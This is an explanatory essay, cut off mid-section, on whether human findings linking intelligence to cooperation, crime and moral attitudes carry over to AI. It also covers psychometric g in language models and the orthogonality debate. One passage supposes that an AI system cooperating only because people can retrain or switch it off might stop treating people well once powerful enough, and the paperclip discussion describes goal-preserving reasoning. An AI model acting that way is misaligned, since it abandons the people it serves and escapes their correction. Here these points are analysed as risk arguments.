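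Half the participants made their choice in front of a video of a man who seemed to be playing the same game and sometimes looked into the camera. The video had no effect on anyone's anonymity, but 56 percent of these participants cooperated, compared with 35 percent of those who faced a blank screen. Kanazawa and Fontaine conclude that people respond to the feeling of being watched even when they know it can't affect them. They suspected that intelligent people respond less to this feeling, but their data could not establish that.

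Other studies point the other way. Proto and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Burks and others with a trust game, in which one player chooses how much money to hand over and the other chooses how much to give in return. More intelligent people handed over more when they moved first. When they moved second, they gave more to partners who had been generous and less to partners who had not. A first mover may be hoping for a return, but a second mover in a game played once gains nothing by giving, so a selfish planner would have kept the money.

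Kanazawa and Fontaine summarize two further studies. In one, people who contributed more than their share to a common fund were more intelligent than those who contributed their share or less. The researchers suggest that such generosity advertises ability, which would again make it partly self-interested. In the other, intelligence made no difference to how Chinese children behaved in standard sharing games. The more intelligent children were more generous only in a complex version in which players swapped roles, so that a child who made an offer would later receive one.

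Research has not settled whether intelligence correlates with generosity when the giver has nothing to gain. Repeated games give clearer and more consistent results, but someone who plans ahead does well in those games.

### Crime and the chance of getting caught

Criminal records depend partly on who gets caught. If more and less intelligent people offended equally often, but the police caught 20 percent of less intelligent offenders and only 10 percent of more intelligent ones, convictions would be twice as common among the less intelligent. Criminologists call this explanation for the difference in conviction rates the *differential detection hypothesis*.

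If the hypothesis is right, offenders whom the police have missed should be more intelligent than those the police know about. If detection explains the whole correlation, offenders as a whole should also be as intelligent as everyone else. Moffitt and Silva (1988), in *IQ and delinquency*, tested the hypothesis with 13-year-olds in the Dunedin Study, which has followed a group of New Zealanders since childhood. They compared offenders known to the police, offenders with no police record, and children who had not offended. The two groups of offenders did not differ significantly in IQ, and both scored lower on average than the non-offenders.

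That is strong evidence against the hypothesis as a complete explanation, at least for offending at 13. It is less conclusive for adults, whose crimes can take more planning and be much harder to trace. Hiding a fraud, for example, takes more skill than hiding the theft of a bicycle.

Later work supports Moffitt and Silva, though less directly. If detection fully explained the correlation, it should disappear when researchers ask people what they have done instead of consulting police files. *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* notes that researchers have found the association in both self-reported and officially recorded crime. *The Role of Dynamic Risk and Protective Factors in Predicting Violent Recidivism* cites a systematic review with the same finding, and puts the average gap between delinquents and others at about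 half a standard deviation, or 7 to 8 IQ points. The link with self-reports may still be modest. *Neuropsychological deficit and self-reported delinquency in an unselected birth cohort* (Moffitt and Silva, 1988), a second paper on the New Zealand children, found that weaknesses in verbal ability, memory and visual-motor skills explained only a small part of the variance in self-reported delinquency beyond what social disadvantage explained.

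Detection may still matter among people who offend repeatedly. *Psychopathy Scores Predict Recidivism in High-risk Youth*, a five-year follow-up study, found that young people with lower IQs were more likely to be rearrested for serious crimes. The paper suggests that intelligence may protect people from risky decisions, or that it may help them avoid getting caught. Rearrest figures alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

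Self-reports are imperfect too, because someone careful enough to hide a crime from the police may also leave it off a questionnaire. Still, the simplest reading of the evidence is that more intelligent people really do offend less, and aren't just caught less often, but this doesn't show that they have better values. Sibling studies, which try to establish whether intelligence causes the difference, can't show that either, because intelligence could reduce crime by making people more prudent. In the example of the £1,000 theft, the person with more to lose steals less, and honest answers to a questionnaire would show it.

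### When good conduct stops paying

If a measure of moral behaviour tracks prudence, it predicts good conduct only while behaving well is in a person's interest. For most people it nearly always is, because nobody is powerful enough to ignore everyone else. Even an able and selfish person needs employers, friends and a tolerable reputation.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how a large difference in power could change this. A selfish player cooperates because a breakdown would reduce their payoff from 48 points a round to 25. Suppose one player is strong enough to do better than that after a breakdown, perhaps by taking what the partner would no longer give, and call this player's payoff *b*. Cooperation then pays the stronger player only if

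δ ≥ 2/(50 − *b*)

When *b* is 25, an 8 percent chance of another round is enough, but the chance must be at least 50 percent when *b* is 46 and 100 percent when *b* is 48. Above 48, no chance is high enough, because the stronger player does better without the partner's cooperation and so no longer faces a dilemma.

Experiments with students can't reproduce such an imbalance, since the players can punish each other equally. The nearest evidence concerns unequal ability. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players how intelligent their partners were. This reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players trusted less intelligent partners less. In a Battle of the Sexes where the two payoffs were not very unequal, more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred.

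An AI system that people can retrain or switch off would have a reason to cooperate with them whatever its final goals were. That reason would disappear if the system became powerful enough to get what it wanted without them. A system that had cooperated only out of prudence might then stop treating people well, while one that cared about them would continue, even if the two had behaved identically until then.

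## What intelligence tests measure, and what AI risk arguments mean by intelligence

In arguments about AI risk, "intelligence" mostly means an agent's ability to bring about the results it wants. That ability would let a selfish system stop cooperating. The human studies used IQ tests, vocabulary tests and logic problems. If those tests measure something else, we can infer little from a correlation between test scores and morality about the ability that could make a machine dangerous.

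### How psychologists obtain *g*

Psychologists give a large group of people the same battery of varied tests, such as vocabulary, arithmetic, memory and mental rotation of shapes. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that scores on such tests are positively correlated. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

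Factor analysis finds a few unobserved variables, called factors, that would reproduce these correlations. If every pair of tests correlated at 0.49, a single factor that correlated at 0.7 with each test would reproduce them all, because 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The 0.7 is the test's *loading*. Its square is the share of the variance in test scores that the factor accounts for, here 49 percent, and the rest comes from skills specific to that test and from measurement error. Real loadings vary, and groups of similar tests usually share smaller factors, but the largest factor, called *g*, typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance. A person's *g* score is a weighted sum of their test scores, with more weight on tests that have higher loadings.

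The calculation doesn't show what *g* is. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes *psychometric g*, the statistical pattern, from *psychological g*, a single capacity in the mind that would explain the pattern. Some psychologists have identified that capacity with the speed of mental processing or with a particular brain network, while others doubt that it exists. In Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory, each test draws on many small abilities, and any two tests share some of them. If there were 100 unrelated abilities and each test added up 50 of them picked at random, two tests would share about 25 abilities and correlate at about 0.5, with no general ability. Another theory, mutualism, is that abilities help each other grow during childhood.

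### Why "IQ 1,000" has no meaning

Because *g* comes from correlations, it describes differences between people and can't be found by testing one person. If everyone had identical scores, there would be no correlations and no *g*, however clever they all were. If everyone gained ten marks on every test, the correlations would stay the same. Nearly everyone can learn a language and recognize faces, so these abilities contribute little to *g*, but a machine without them would lack much of what we call intelligence.

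An IQ score shows how a person ranks on a test compared with a large sample of people, usually of similar age. Test makers convert each rank into a position on the bell curve, so someone who does better than 84 percent of the sample gets 115, and someone who does better than about 98 percent gets 130. The scores don't measure how much more the second person can do, just as finishing positions in a race don't show the runners' speeds.

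An IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above average. On the bell curve, about one person in 10<sup>784</sup> would score that high, so there is no human norm to compare the score with. The top rank among the about 8 billion people alive corresponds to an IQ of only about 195. A machine that answered every question correctly would get the same maximum score as a machine a thousand times more capable.

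Researchers can still give a machine an IQ test and compare its score with human norms, but the score may predict less than it would for a person. A vocabulary score helps predict a person's other abilities because those abilities are correlated in people. In 2011, IBM's Watson system beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. As Ilić and Gignac recount, the psychologist Douglas Detterman argued that Watson would probably do badly at reasoning tasks because its makers had designed it for the quiz. He proposed testing computers on new IQ tests written by experts, with a harder version in which the makers could not add data or algorithms to suit the tests.

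### Intelligence as success at goals

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that did not depend on humans. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they define intelligence, roughly, as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In the mathematical version, an environment is anything that a computer program can describe, such as a maze or a game. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is just a number. The agent's intelligence is the sum of the rewards it can expect across all such environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

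Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

For example, an environment that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. An agent that earns 0.9 in the first and nothing in the second gets a total of 0.1125, which is more than the roughly 0.101 for an agent that earns 0.8 in the first and a perfect 1 in the second. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. The measure is also hard to use.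 In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) note that it is only "asymptotically computable", meaning that a computer can get closer to the value with more work but can't calculate it exactly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk, proposed a different measure, *optimization power*. Rank every possible outcome by how much the agent wants it, and find the fraction *p* that are at least as good as the outcome the agent achieved. The optimization power, in bits, is

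log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*)

A row of ten switches has 1,024 possible settings. A person who wants all ten on and succeeds has reached the best 1/1,024 of outcomes, which is 10 bits. Each further bit halves the fraction of outcomes that would have been as good. A random setting has a 1 in 1,024 chance of succeeding, so a single success could be luck, and better tools can raise the number of bits without making anyone cleverer. Possible states of the world are also much harder to count than the settings of ten switches.

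Both measures apply to a single agent, need no human norm, and take the agent's goal as given. A person who wants all ten switches off and succeeds gets the same 10 bits as the person who wants them all on. Legg and Hutter's formula includes both an environment that rewards curing patients and one that rewards poisoning them, and it weights each only by the length of its description. A high score on either measure therefore does not show whether the agent's goals are good.

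Arbital illustrates the idea with aliens who offer people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make many paperclips, so an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use the same reasoning.

Intelligence and goals could still be related in practice even if a definition of intelligence leaves goals out. The definition of height doesn't mention weight, but tall people tend to weigh more. Some risk arguments also don't fit Legg and Hutter's formula neatly. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips might score low on it, because few environments reward making paperclips and the machine might ignore other rewards.

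IQ tests partly measure the ability to achieve goals. Krakauer notes that *g* strongly predicts job performance, education and health, so people with high scores probably get more of what they want. But a machine could also become more effective by running faster or making thousands of copies of itself, and the people in the human studies don't differ from one another in comparable ways.

### Müller and Cannon's objection

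In 2021 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that the case for existential risk from AI depends on using "intelligence" in two senses. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives their version of the argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
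3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

Müller and Cannon say that premise 1 is about *general intelligence*, which covers every mental ability that matters, while premise 2 is about *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to pursue whatever goal one has. If they are right, the conclusion doesn't follow. Ethics is one of the subjects people think about, so a machine with superhuman general intelligence would be better at it than we are. It could see that killing everyone to make paperclips was wrong and choose a better goal.

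They challenge their opponents to say where this process would fail. The machine might be unable to reflect on its goals, might not bother to, might reflect without changing them, or might change them without acting on the new ones. Häggström, a mathematician, says a superintelligent machine would be able to reflect, because it would have every ability that people have. He says it would also act on any new goal, because in AI theory a machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He thinks the machine would sometimes reflect but rarely change its goal.

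Häggström's reason is that a machine needs some criterion for comparing two goals. A machine whose goal is to have more paperclips might consider switching to the preservation of ecosystems. It still has the paperclip goal while it is deciding, so it judges each option by how many paperclips will result, and it will nearly always keep its present goal. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as a more powerful machine that threatens to destroy every paperclip in sight unless the first machine switches goals, and promises to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> if it does. Switching would then be the best way to get paperclips.

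Müller and Cannon also describe a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at the board game Go. They say risk theorists readily imagine it robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but never imagine it realizing that keeping a promise is better than breaking one. Häggström replies that the machine could consider that idea and still reject it. If "better" means "wins more games", then keeping a promise that has no effect on the game isn't better, and an intelligent machine wouldn't think it was. This reply depends on what "better" means. Moral realists hold that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone wants, and Häggström accepts that the possibility of moral realism leaves some of the argument unsettled.

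He concludes that all intelligence can be treated as instrumental, since he can't think of a mental ability that serves no goal. This answers the charge of ambiguity well. A machine could be excellent at ethical reasoning and use it only to predict or persuade people, just as a fraudster can understand honesty well.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a brilliant paperclip maximizer could not come to see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine that switched goals would never have been a true paperclip maximizer. His reply makes it true by definition that a paperclip maximizer keeps its goal, but it works less well as a prediction about the machines developers will build, because it assumes a machine with one clear final goal. Häggström himself doubts that people have one.

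One could also define intelligence to include having reasonable goals. Arbital calls this a "thick" definition, and argues that a machine able to build vast structures around stars is just as powerful whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. Under a thick definition, intelligent machines would have reasonable goals, but someone would still need to show that powerful machines will be intelligent in that sense.

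### The general factor in AI models

Researchers have also looked for a general factor among language models, the systems behind chatbots. Ilić and Gignac collected the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of subjects such as history, mathematics and common sense. They had started with 3,862 models and dropped about 85 percent, mostly because those models were too similar to others. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance.

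The correlations are so high partly because many of the tests had hundreds of questions, which reduces measurement error. Among the six tests with the fewest questions, the average correlation was 0.63. All the tests also used text, but even the verbal parts of a standard human IQ battery correlate with each other at only 0.55 to 0.60 on average.

Later studies also found a dominant factor. Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) used a public leaderboard of models, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used 156 models. The most recent study, Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), used scores published on 6 July 2026 and included tests based on paid professional work.

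| Study | Models | Tests | Variance that goes with the largest factor | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% of total | No adjustment |
| Kearns | Public leaderboard | 19 | 72% of shared | Average correlation falls from 0.64 to 0.48 (model size) |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of total | 77% (release date) |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% of total | No adjustment |
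| Zhu | 96 versions | 12 | 74.5% of shared | 59.6% (release date) |

"Shared" variance excludes whatever is specific to a single test, so percentages of shared variance are not comparable with percentages of total variance. Even weak models would produce a strong factor if those that were slightly better at one task were also slightly better at the rest, so a strong factor doesn't mean that the models are very capable.

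The adjustments matter because models differ in ways that people don't. Release date is a possible confounder, since newer models tend to be better at everything. Size is another, because models improve fairly predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more text. Kearns argues that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for size, and points out that human populations have no equivalent of this relationship. When he fitted a statistical model in which size could affect several abilities at once, two large factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41 and 36 percent of the shared variance.

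Adjusting for release date is less decisive. In Zhu's data the drop was 14.9 percentage points, but the margin of error ran from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7, so there may have been no real drop. Release date also reflects genuine progress, some of which the adjustment removes. Krakauer found that a general factor remained after the adjustment, but reports that it weakened as developers began to specialize. It explained 92 percent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77 percent among those from the following six months, though each group had only seven models.

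Even a general factor that survives every adjustment might not have the same causes as human *g*. Krakauer points out that developers train models on overlapping text and try to improve scores on well-known tests. Either practice could make scores on different tests rise together without a common ability causing it. Questionnaires raise a similar problem. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) cites evidence that models' answers don't fall into the patterns psychologists expect from people, and suggests that the traits that distinguish people may not apply straightforwardly to models.

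People differ in *g* because of their genes, schooling and upbringing, and some of these causes may also affect how they treat others. But if one model scores higher than another because its developer used more computing power, there is no reason to expect the human correlation between *g* and conduct to hold for those two models.

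## Whether intelligence causes the moral differences

The inference from people to machines works only if intelligence itself causes some of the moral differences between people. The correlation might instead come from confounders such as a calm home or good teachers, which a machine doesn't get when a developer makes it more capable.

### How a third factor creates a correlation

Suppose that people one standard deviation higher in intelligence score 0.20 SDs higher for moral conduct, and that a secure childhood also improves conduct. A researcher who looks only at intelligence and conduct will credit intelligence with some of what childhood did. The omitted-variable formula gives the size of the error:

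observed slope = true effect + (effect of the confounder × its slope on intelligence)

The confounder's slope on intelligence is the average difference in childhood security between people one SD apart in intelligence. If that is 0.5 SDs, and each SD of security raises conduct by 0.3 SDs among equally intelligent people, then

true effect = 0.20 − (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.05

Three quarters of the apparent effect of intelligence came from childhood. A confounder can also hide an effect. If city children did better on tests but learned to ignore strangers, the true effect of intelligence would be larger than the observed slope.

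Researchers can adjust for a confounder they have measured, but adjusting for a crude measure removes only part of the error. If they knew only the father's occupation, adjusting for it might lower the slope from 0.20 to 0.15, and they could wrongly conclude that intelligence caused the remaining 0.15.

Family income may explain less of the link between intelligence and violent crime than it seems to. A Finnish study of more than 650,000 people, *No causal associations between childhood family income and subsequent psychiatric disorders*, compared siblings and found no causal association between childhood family income and later arrests for violent crime. If income has no effect on violence, it can't explain why less intelligent people commit more violent crime, though other features of poorer families still might.

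Social norms can produce a correlation in a different way. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* presents a model in which some moral opinions have arguments that listeners consider better, and people must understand an argument to be persuaded by it. More able people therefore adopt those opinions more often. Intelligence does affect moral opinions in this model, but the direction of the effect depends on the arguments in circulation.

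The effect can reverse between groups. *Class background influences whether genetic predisposition for intelligence drives you left or right* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which people with a stronger genetic predisposition for cognitive performance tended to favour left-wing economic policies if they had grown up poor and right-wing ones if they had grown up wealthy. A study that mixed the two groups could find a correlation near zero, even though ability mattered in both.

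### Why education is hard to handle

Education can be a confounder, if schooling raises test scores and also improves conduct, and researchers should then adjust for it. But it can also be a *mediator*, a step on the causal path from intelligence to conduct, if intelligent people stay in school longer and school changes how they behave. Adjusting for education then removes part of the real effect.

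If education replaces childhood security in the example above, the same numbers fit two causal explanations. The true effect of intelligence is 0.05 if education is a confounder, but if education is a mediator, the total effect is 0.20, of which 0.15 works through schooling. A researcher can't choose between these answers from the correlations alone, without knowing what caused what.

Adjusting for a mediator can also create an error, as Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) warn in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* Students who got into university with lower test scores may have done so by working harder. Comparing equally educated people then partly means comparing clever people with hard-working ones. If hard-working people also behave better, intelligence will seem to improve behaviour less than it does.

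Education might also be a *moderator*, a condition that determines whether intelligence has an effect. *Is Progressive Ideology on the Test?* (Isen, Ludeke and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with families in the Minnesota Twin Family Study. *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college* (Petrova, 2026) describes that paper's methods and results in detail.

Isen and colleagues began with 3,291 middle-aged parents, who had taken intelligence tests and answered questions about obscenity, religious authority and strict parental discipline. Among parents who had been to college, the more intelligent ones held clearly less traditional attitudes. The link was fairly weak among those whose education ended with high school.

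That comparison can't show which came first, so the researchers also followed 2,769 of the families' children, who answered the questions at 17, 24 and 29. At 17, before most of them had started college, intelligence was not linked to nontraditional attitudes. Those who later enrolled at a four-year university were, if anything, slightly more traditional than the others.

People who never went to college then became slightly more traditional during their twenties, and their intelligence made no measurable difference to how their views changed. College-goers became less traditional, and the more intelligent ones changed most. This pattern was strongest among people who went on to graduate or professional school.

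The researchers had measured attitudes before college, so they could rule out the explanation that colleges admitted teenagers who were already less traditional. But more intelligent students may have gone to more progressive colleges, and people who skip college often marry and have children earlier, which might make them more traditional. Also, most participants were white people from the Upper Midwest.

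The lack of a link at 17 also needs cautious interpretation. *The clashing nature of rebelliousness*, a study of 3,330 seventeen-year-olds, found that those with nontraditional attitudes had lower grades and tended to have sex earlier. At that age, teenagers may reject tradition out of rebelliousness, which is more common among the less intelligent. This could cancel out a tendency for intelligent teenagers to reject it for other reasons, like the city children in the earlier example.

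Isen and colleagues think that professors and courses had more influence than classmates, because earlier research suggests that intelligent people are better at resisting peer pressure. They also suggest that intelligent students may be quicker to notice that support for social change carries prestige at universities, and to adjust what they say they believe. Either way, the students' intelligence seems to have helped them absorb the values around them. Bright students at a college with different values would presumably absorb those instead, though the study did not test this.

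These are social attitudes, not morality itself. A person who respects religious authority and believes in strict parenting may be just as honest and kind as one who doesn't. *College and the "Culture War"* looked at moral attitudes more directly and found the most consistent effects among students of the humanities, arts and social sciences. But the effects also depended on their parents' politics, with no significant effect on moral relativism among students with liberal parents, or on concern for social order among students with conservative parents.

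### Childhood and acquired knowledge

Childhood circumstances may also strengthen or weaken the effect of intelligence. Dawson (2026), in *What Childhood Leaves Behind*, examined whether 24,140 adults in the United Kingdom thought most people could be trusted. More intelligent people were more trusting on average, but the link was significantly weaker among those with disadvantaged childhoods. The University of Bath's *Childhood disadvantage can limit the social benefits of intelligence later in life* reports that the effect was about half the size in this group.

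Petrova (2026) explains in *Intelligence makes people more trusting, but early hardship cuts this benefit in half* that Dawson counted people as disadvantaged if they had at least two of four hardships by the age of 14: living outside a two-parent household, or having parents who were unemployed, had no qualifications or worked in routine, low-status jobs. Disadvantaged people scored lower on the ability tests and trusted others less. A hard childhood is therefore a confounder, because it helps to create the correlation between ability and trust, and a moderator, because the correlation is weaker among disadvantaged people.

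Dawson's explanation is that an intelligent child in a stable place learns that trusting people is beneficial, while one who grows up among crime and unreliable institutions has less chance to learn this. He found a similar difference between countries, where the link was much weaker in poorer ones. In *Disadvantaged childhoods create hidden barriers that limit social mobility*, he describes a second study, of English adults over 50. Genetic variants associated with success in education tended to go with patience and forward planning in people from better-off homes, and with caution and attention to threats in people from disadvantaged ones.

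If Dawson is right, intelligence makes people better at learning how others behave, so they become more trusting where others are trustworthy. That is good judgement, but it gives little reason to expect intelligence to produce trust or cooperation everywhere. The evidence is limited because participants answered only one survey question about trust and took the ability tests as adults, when their childhoods could already have affected their scores.

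Intelligence tests measure knowledge as well as reasoning. Psychologists distinguish *crystallized* intelligence, which is acquired knowledge and skills, from *fluid* intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. *Cognitive Ability and Personal Values* (Anglim and Marty, 2024), the Australian study, measured crystallized intelligence with a verbal test and fluid intelligence with an abstract reasoning test. Its 15,552 participants were job applicants, and the more intelligent ones put more weight on benevolence and universalism (understanding and tolerance).

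According to Hedrih, crystallized intelligence accounted for these links entirely. People who were better at abstract reasoning cared no more about helping others, and differed only in valuing security and tradition less. Political attitudes seem to follow a similar pattern. PsyPost's *Verbal IQ predicts political participation and liberal attitudes* describes two large groups in Minnesota in which verbal IQ predicted liberal attitudes about twice as strongly as performance IQ, which relies less on language.

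If reasoning ability made people more benevolent, benevolence should have correlated with scores on the abstract test. The result fits better with the idea that people learn these values from what they read and hear. Reasoning could still contribute by helping people acquire knowledge, but then one would expect at least a faint link with the abstract test. All the correlations in this study were weak, and the participants were applying for jobs, which gave them a reason to present themselves as kind.

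### Comparing brothers

Brothers who grow up together share parents, a neighbourhood and, for the most part, a standard of living. If the more intelligent brother still behaves better, none of these can explain the difference, as long as they were the same for both.

Frisell and colleagues used this method to study violent crime. They linked Swedish registers for 700,514 men born between 1961 and 1975, nearly all of whom had to take an intelligence test for military service at about 18, and looked for violent crime convictions up to 2009. Two earlier sibling studies had found no significant link within families, but with 105 delinquents in one and 411 twins in the other, they could easily have missed a link.

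Across all the men, those with lower scores were more likely to have a conviction. Adjusting for family income, single motherhood and town size changed the coefficient only from −0.19 to −0.18, but comparing brothers changed it more.

| Pairs | Ordinary comparison | Comparison within pairs | Expected within pairs without confounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-brothers raised apart | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.17 to −0.16 |
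| Half-brothers raised together | −0.18 | −0.13 | −0.17 to −0.16 |
| Full brothers | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.17 to −0.14 |

The coefficients come from a probit model, which converts a score on the bell curve into a probability. Each coefficient is the change in that score per half SD of intelligence. If 5 percent of men of average intelligence had a conviction, about 2 percent of men one SD higher would have one with a coefficient of −0.19, and about 3 percent with a coefficient of −0.10.

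The last column is there because errors in the test shrink the coefficient more when researchers compare brothers. Suppose 20 percent of the variance in scores is error. Full brothers' scores correlate at 0.49, so comparing them removes about half the variance but none of the error. Error then makes up about 39 percent of the remaining variance, and the coefficient shrinks even if there is no confounding.

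Test error could explain the whole drop for half-brothers raised apart, but not for brothers raised together, so something in their shared upbringing must account for part of the original link. Frisell and colleagues suggest parenting, but had no data to test this. The coefficient for full brothers is still about 60 to 70 percent of what one would expect without confounding. This result, from 119,195 pairs of brothers, is strong evidence for the view that intelligence makes people less violent.

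Comparing brothers doesn't prove that intelligence causes the difference in convictions, because brothers also differ in other ways. Full brothers share only about half of the genes on which people differ, so the comparison can't separate the effect of intelligence from that of traits such as impulsiveness that run in families to a similar degree. A brother with a much lower score may also have had an accident or illness that affected both his test result and his temper. Because the outcome measured is convictions, part of the link may come from less able offenders being easier to catch.

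### Twins and genes

*Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment* (Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar comparison to political attitudes in over 300 Minnesota families, many with adopted children. The children took IQ tests at about 15 and answered questions about politics in their early thirties. The attitude closest to morality was authoritarianism, which includes approval of obedience, convention and harsh treatment of rule-breakers.

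People one SD higher in IQ scored 0.35 SDs further to the left on a combined scale. Between siblings, the figure fell only to 0.26. The sibling figure for authoritarianism was −0.35, so the more intelligent sibling tended to be less authoritarian. Edwards and colleagues also cite a study of around 700 Swedish siblings in which the link between IQ and political values was about as strong within families as outside them.

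They then used DNA to deal with experiences that siblings don't share. A *polygenic score* adds up the small effects of many genetic variants associated with a trait, in this case performance on cognitive tests. Which variants a child gets from each parent is a matter of chance. Once researchers adjust for the parents' average score, a child who scores higher than expected has simply been lucky, and no feature of the child's upbringing can have caused the luck. The effect of intelligence is then

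effect of the polygenic score on attitudes ÷ effect of the polygenic score on IQ

If a score one SD higher raised IQ by 0.25 SDs and shifted attitudes by 0.10, the effect of IQ on attitudes would be 0.10 divided by 0.25, or 0.40. Edwards and colleagues got 0.54 for the combined scale and −0.67 for authoritarianism. Both estimates are probably too large in magnitude. The study had only a 40 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.3 on the combined scale, and in a study that small, an estimate usually reaches statistical significance only if it overestimates the true effect.

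The method also assumes that the genes affect attitudes only through intelligence. If the same genes made people more open to new experiences, and openness made them less authoritarian, the calculation would count that effect as an effect of intelligence.

Comparing identical twins helps test whether intelligence causes the moral differences, because they have practically the same genes and the same home. *Reconsidering the Relationship Between Intelligence and Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Ruks, Kandler and colleagues, 2026) related the IQs of 6,144 German twins to their attitudes four years later. In the whole sample, as in earlier research, more intelligent people scored lower on both right-wing authoritarianism and social dominance orientation, which is a preference for some groups to rank above others.

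When Ruks and colleagues compared identical twins, they found that confounding had "substantially inflated" both links. Shared genes explained part of the inflation for authoritarianism, and shared upbringing explained most of it for social dominance. The study is a preprint, but its sample is much larger than the Minnesota study's, and its statistical model was designed to allow for measurement error. It suggests that the sibling results overstate the effect of intelligence on authoritarian attitudes, because siblings differ in their genes, but it doesn't suggest that the effect is zero.

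Education has the same problem. Eftedal, Kleppesto and colleagues (2026), in *The relationship between educational attainment and Right-Wing Authoritarianism*, studied 1,264 Norwegian twins to find out why educated people are less authoritarian. They attributed 25 percent of the link to genes and 47 percent to the environment twins share. The remaining 28 percent could be an effect of education, or of experiences that only one twin had. This weakens the case that college itself changed the Minnesota students, although Isen and colleagues had the advantage of tracking how attitudes changed over time.

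### School reforms

In the studies so far, researchers compared people whose differences no one had planned. Governments sometimes change how long children stay in school, starting in some places before others, so two similar children can get different amounts of schooling because of where and when they were born rather than because of their ability or their parents' ambition.

*The Effect of Education on Criminal Convictions and Incarceration* (Hjalmarsson, Holmlund and Lindquist, 2015) used a Swedish reform of compulsory schooling in this way, matching it with more than 30 years of crime records. An earlier version of the paper estimates that the reform increased education by an average of 0.28 years for males and 0.16 years for females. The additional schooling significantly reduced convictions among men.

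This is good evidence that schooling reduces crime, but besides developing the mind, schooling leads to better jobs and keeps teenagers busy. *Education and criminal behavior* (2015) examined another Swedish reform, which made upper-secondary education longer and more general. Property crime fell, but violent crime did not fall significantly. The effect was concentrated in the third year after enrolment, which suggests that pupils committed fewer crimes largely because they were in school. If the reform had worked by making them more intelligent, the effect should have lasted after they left.

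Some effects of schooling do last, even into the next generation. *The effect of education policy on crime* reports that a major Swedish reform reduced crime among the pupils it affected and, later, among their children. The children benefited only if their father had been through the reformed system, and the evidence pointed to better parenting rather than more money. This supports Frisell and colleagues' suspicion that parenting explains part of the link between intelligence and violence. But parenting is a confounder only if it also affects children's test scores, and crime records can't show whether it did.

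## Differences between people and changes within one mind

Comparing brothers or twins removes many confounders but still means comparing different people, whereas a developer who makes an AI system more capable changes one system. To predict the result, we would need to know what happens when one individual becomes more intelligent, and we can't learn that from a correlation across people. The effect within one individual can even have the opposite sign from the correlation.

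The standard example, from the methodologist Ellen Hamaker, is about typing. People who type faster tend to make fewer mistakes, because experienced typists are both quicker and more accurate. But a typist who tries to go faster than usual makes more mistakes. Kurz (2019), in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, simulated this with 50 typists, each measured 50 times. Speed and errors correlated at −0.70 across typists at one moment, but at around 0.3 within each typist over time.

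Both figures come from the same data. A typist's speed at any moment is their usual speed plus a temporary deviation, and the same goes for their errors. If the deviations are unrelated to the usual levels, covariance (a correlation before anyone rescales it to lie between −1 and 1) splits into two parts:

covariance across people = covariance of usual levels + covariance of deviations

Kurz set the first part at −0.80 and the second at about +0.02, because his typists differed from each other four times as much as each one varied over time. The snapshot across people therefore depends almost entirely on differences between typists, and hardly at all on what happens when one of them speeds up.

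A typist who takes lessons for a year, however, will probably become both faster and more accurate, as the comparison across people would suggest. *Integrating Intra and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* attributes the pattern across people to a third variable, typing ability, which improves both speed and accuracy. A typist can raise that ability by taking lessons but not by hurrying. So whether a correlation across people predicts what happens to one person depends on how that person changes.

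### When group results apply to individuals

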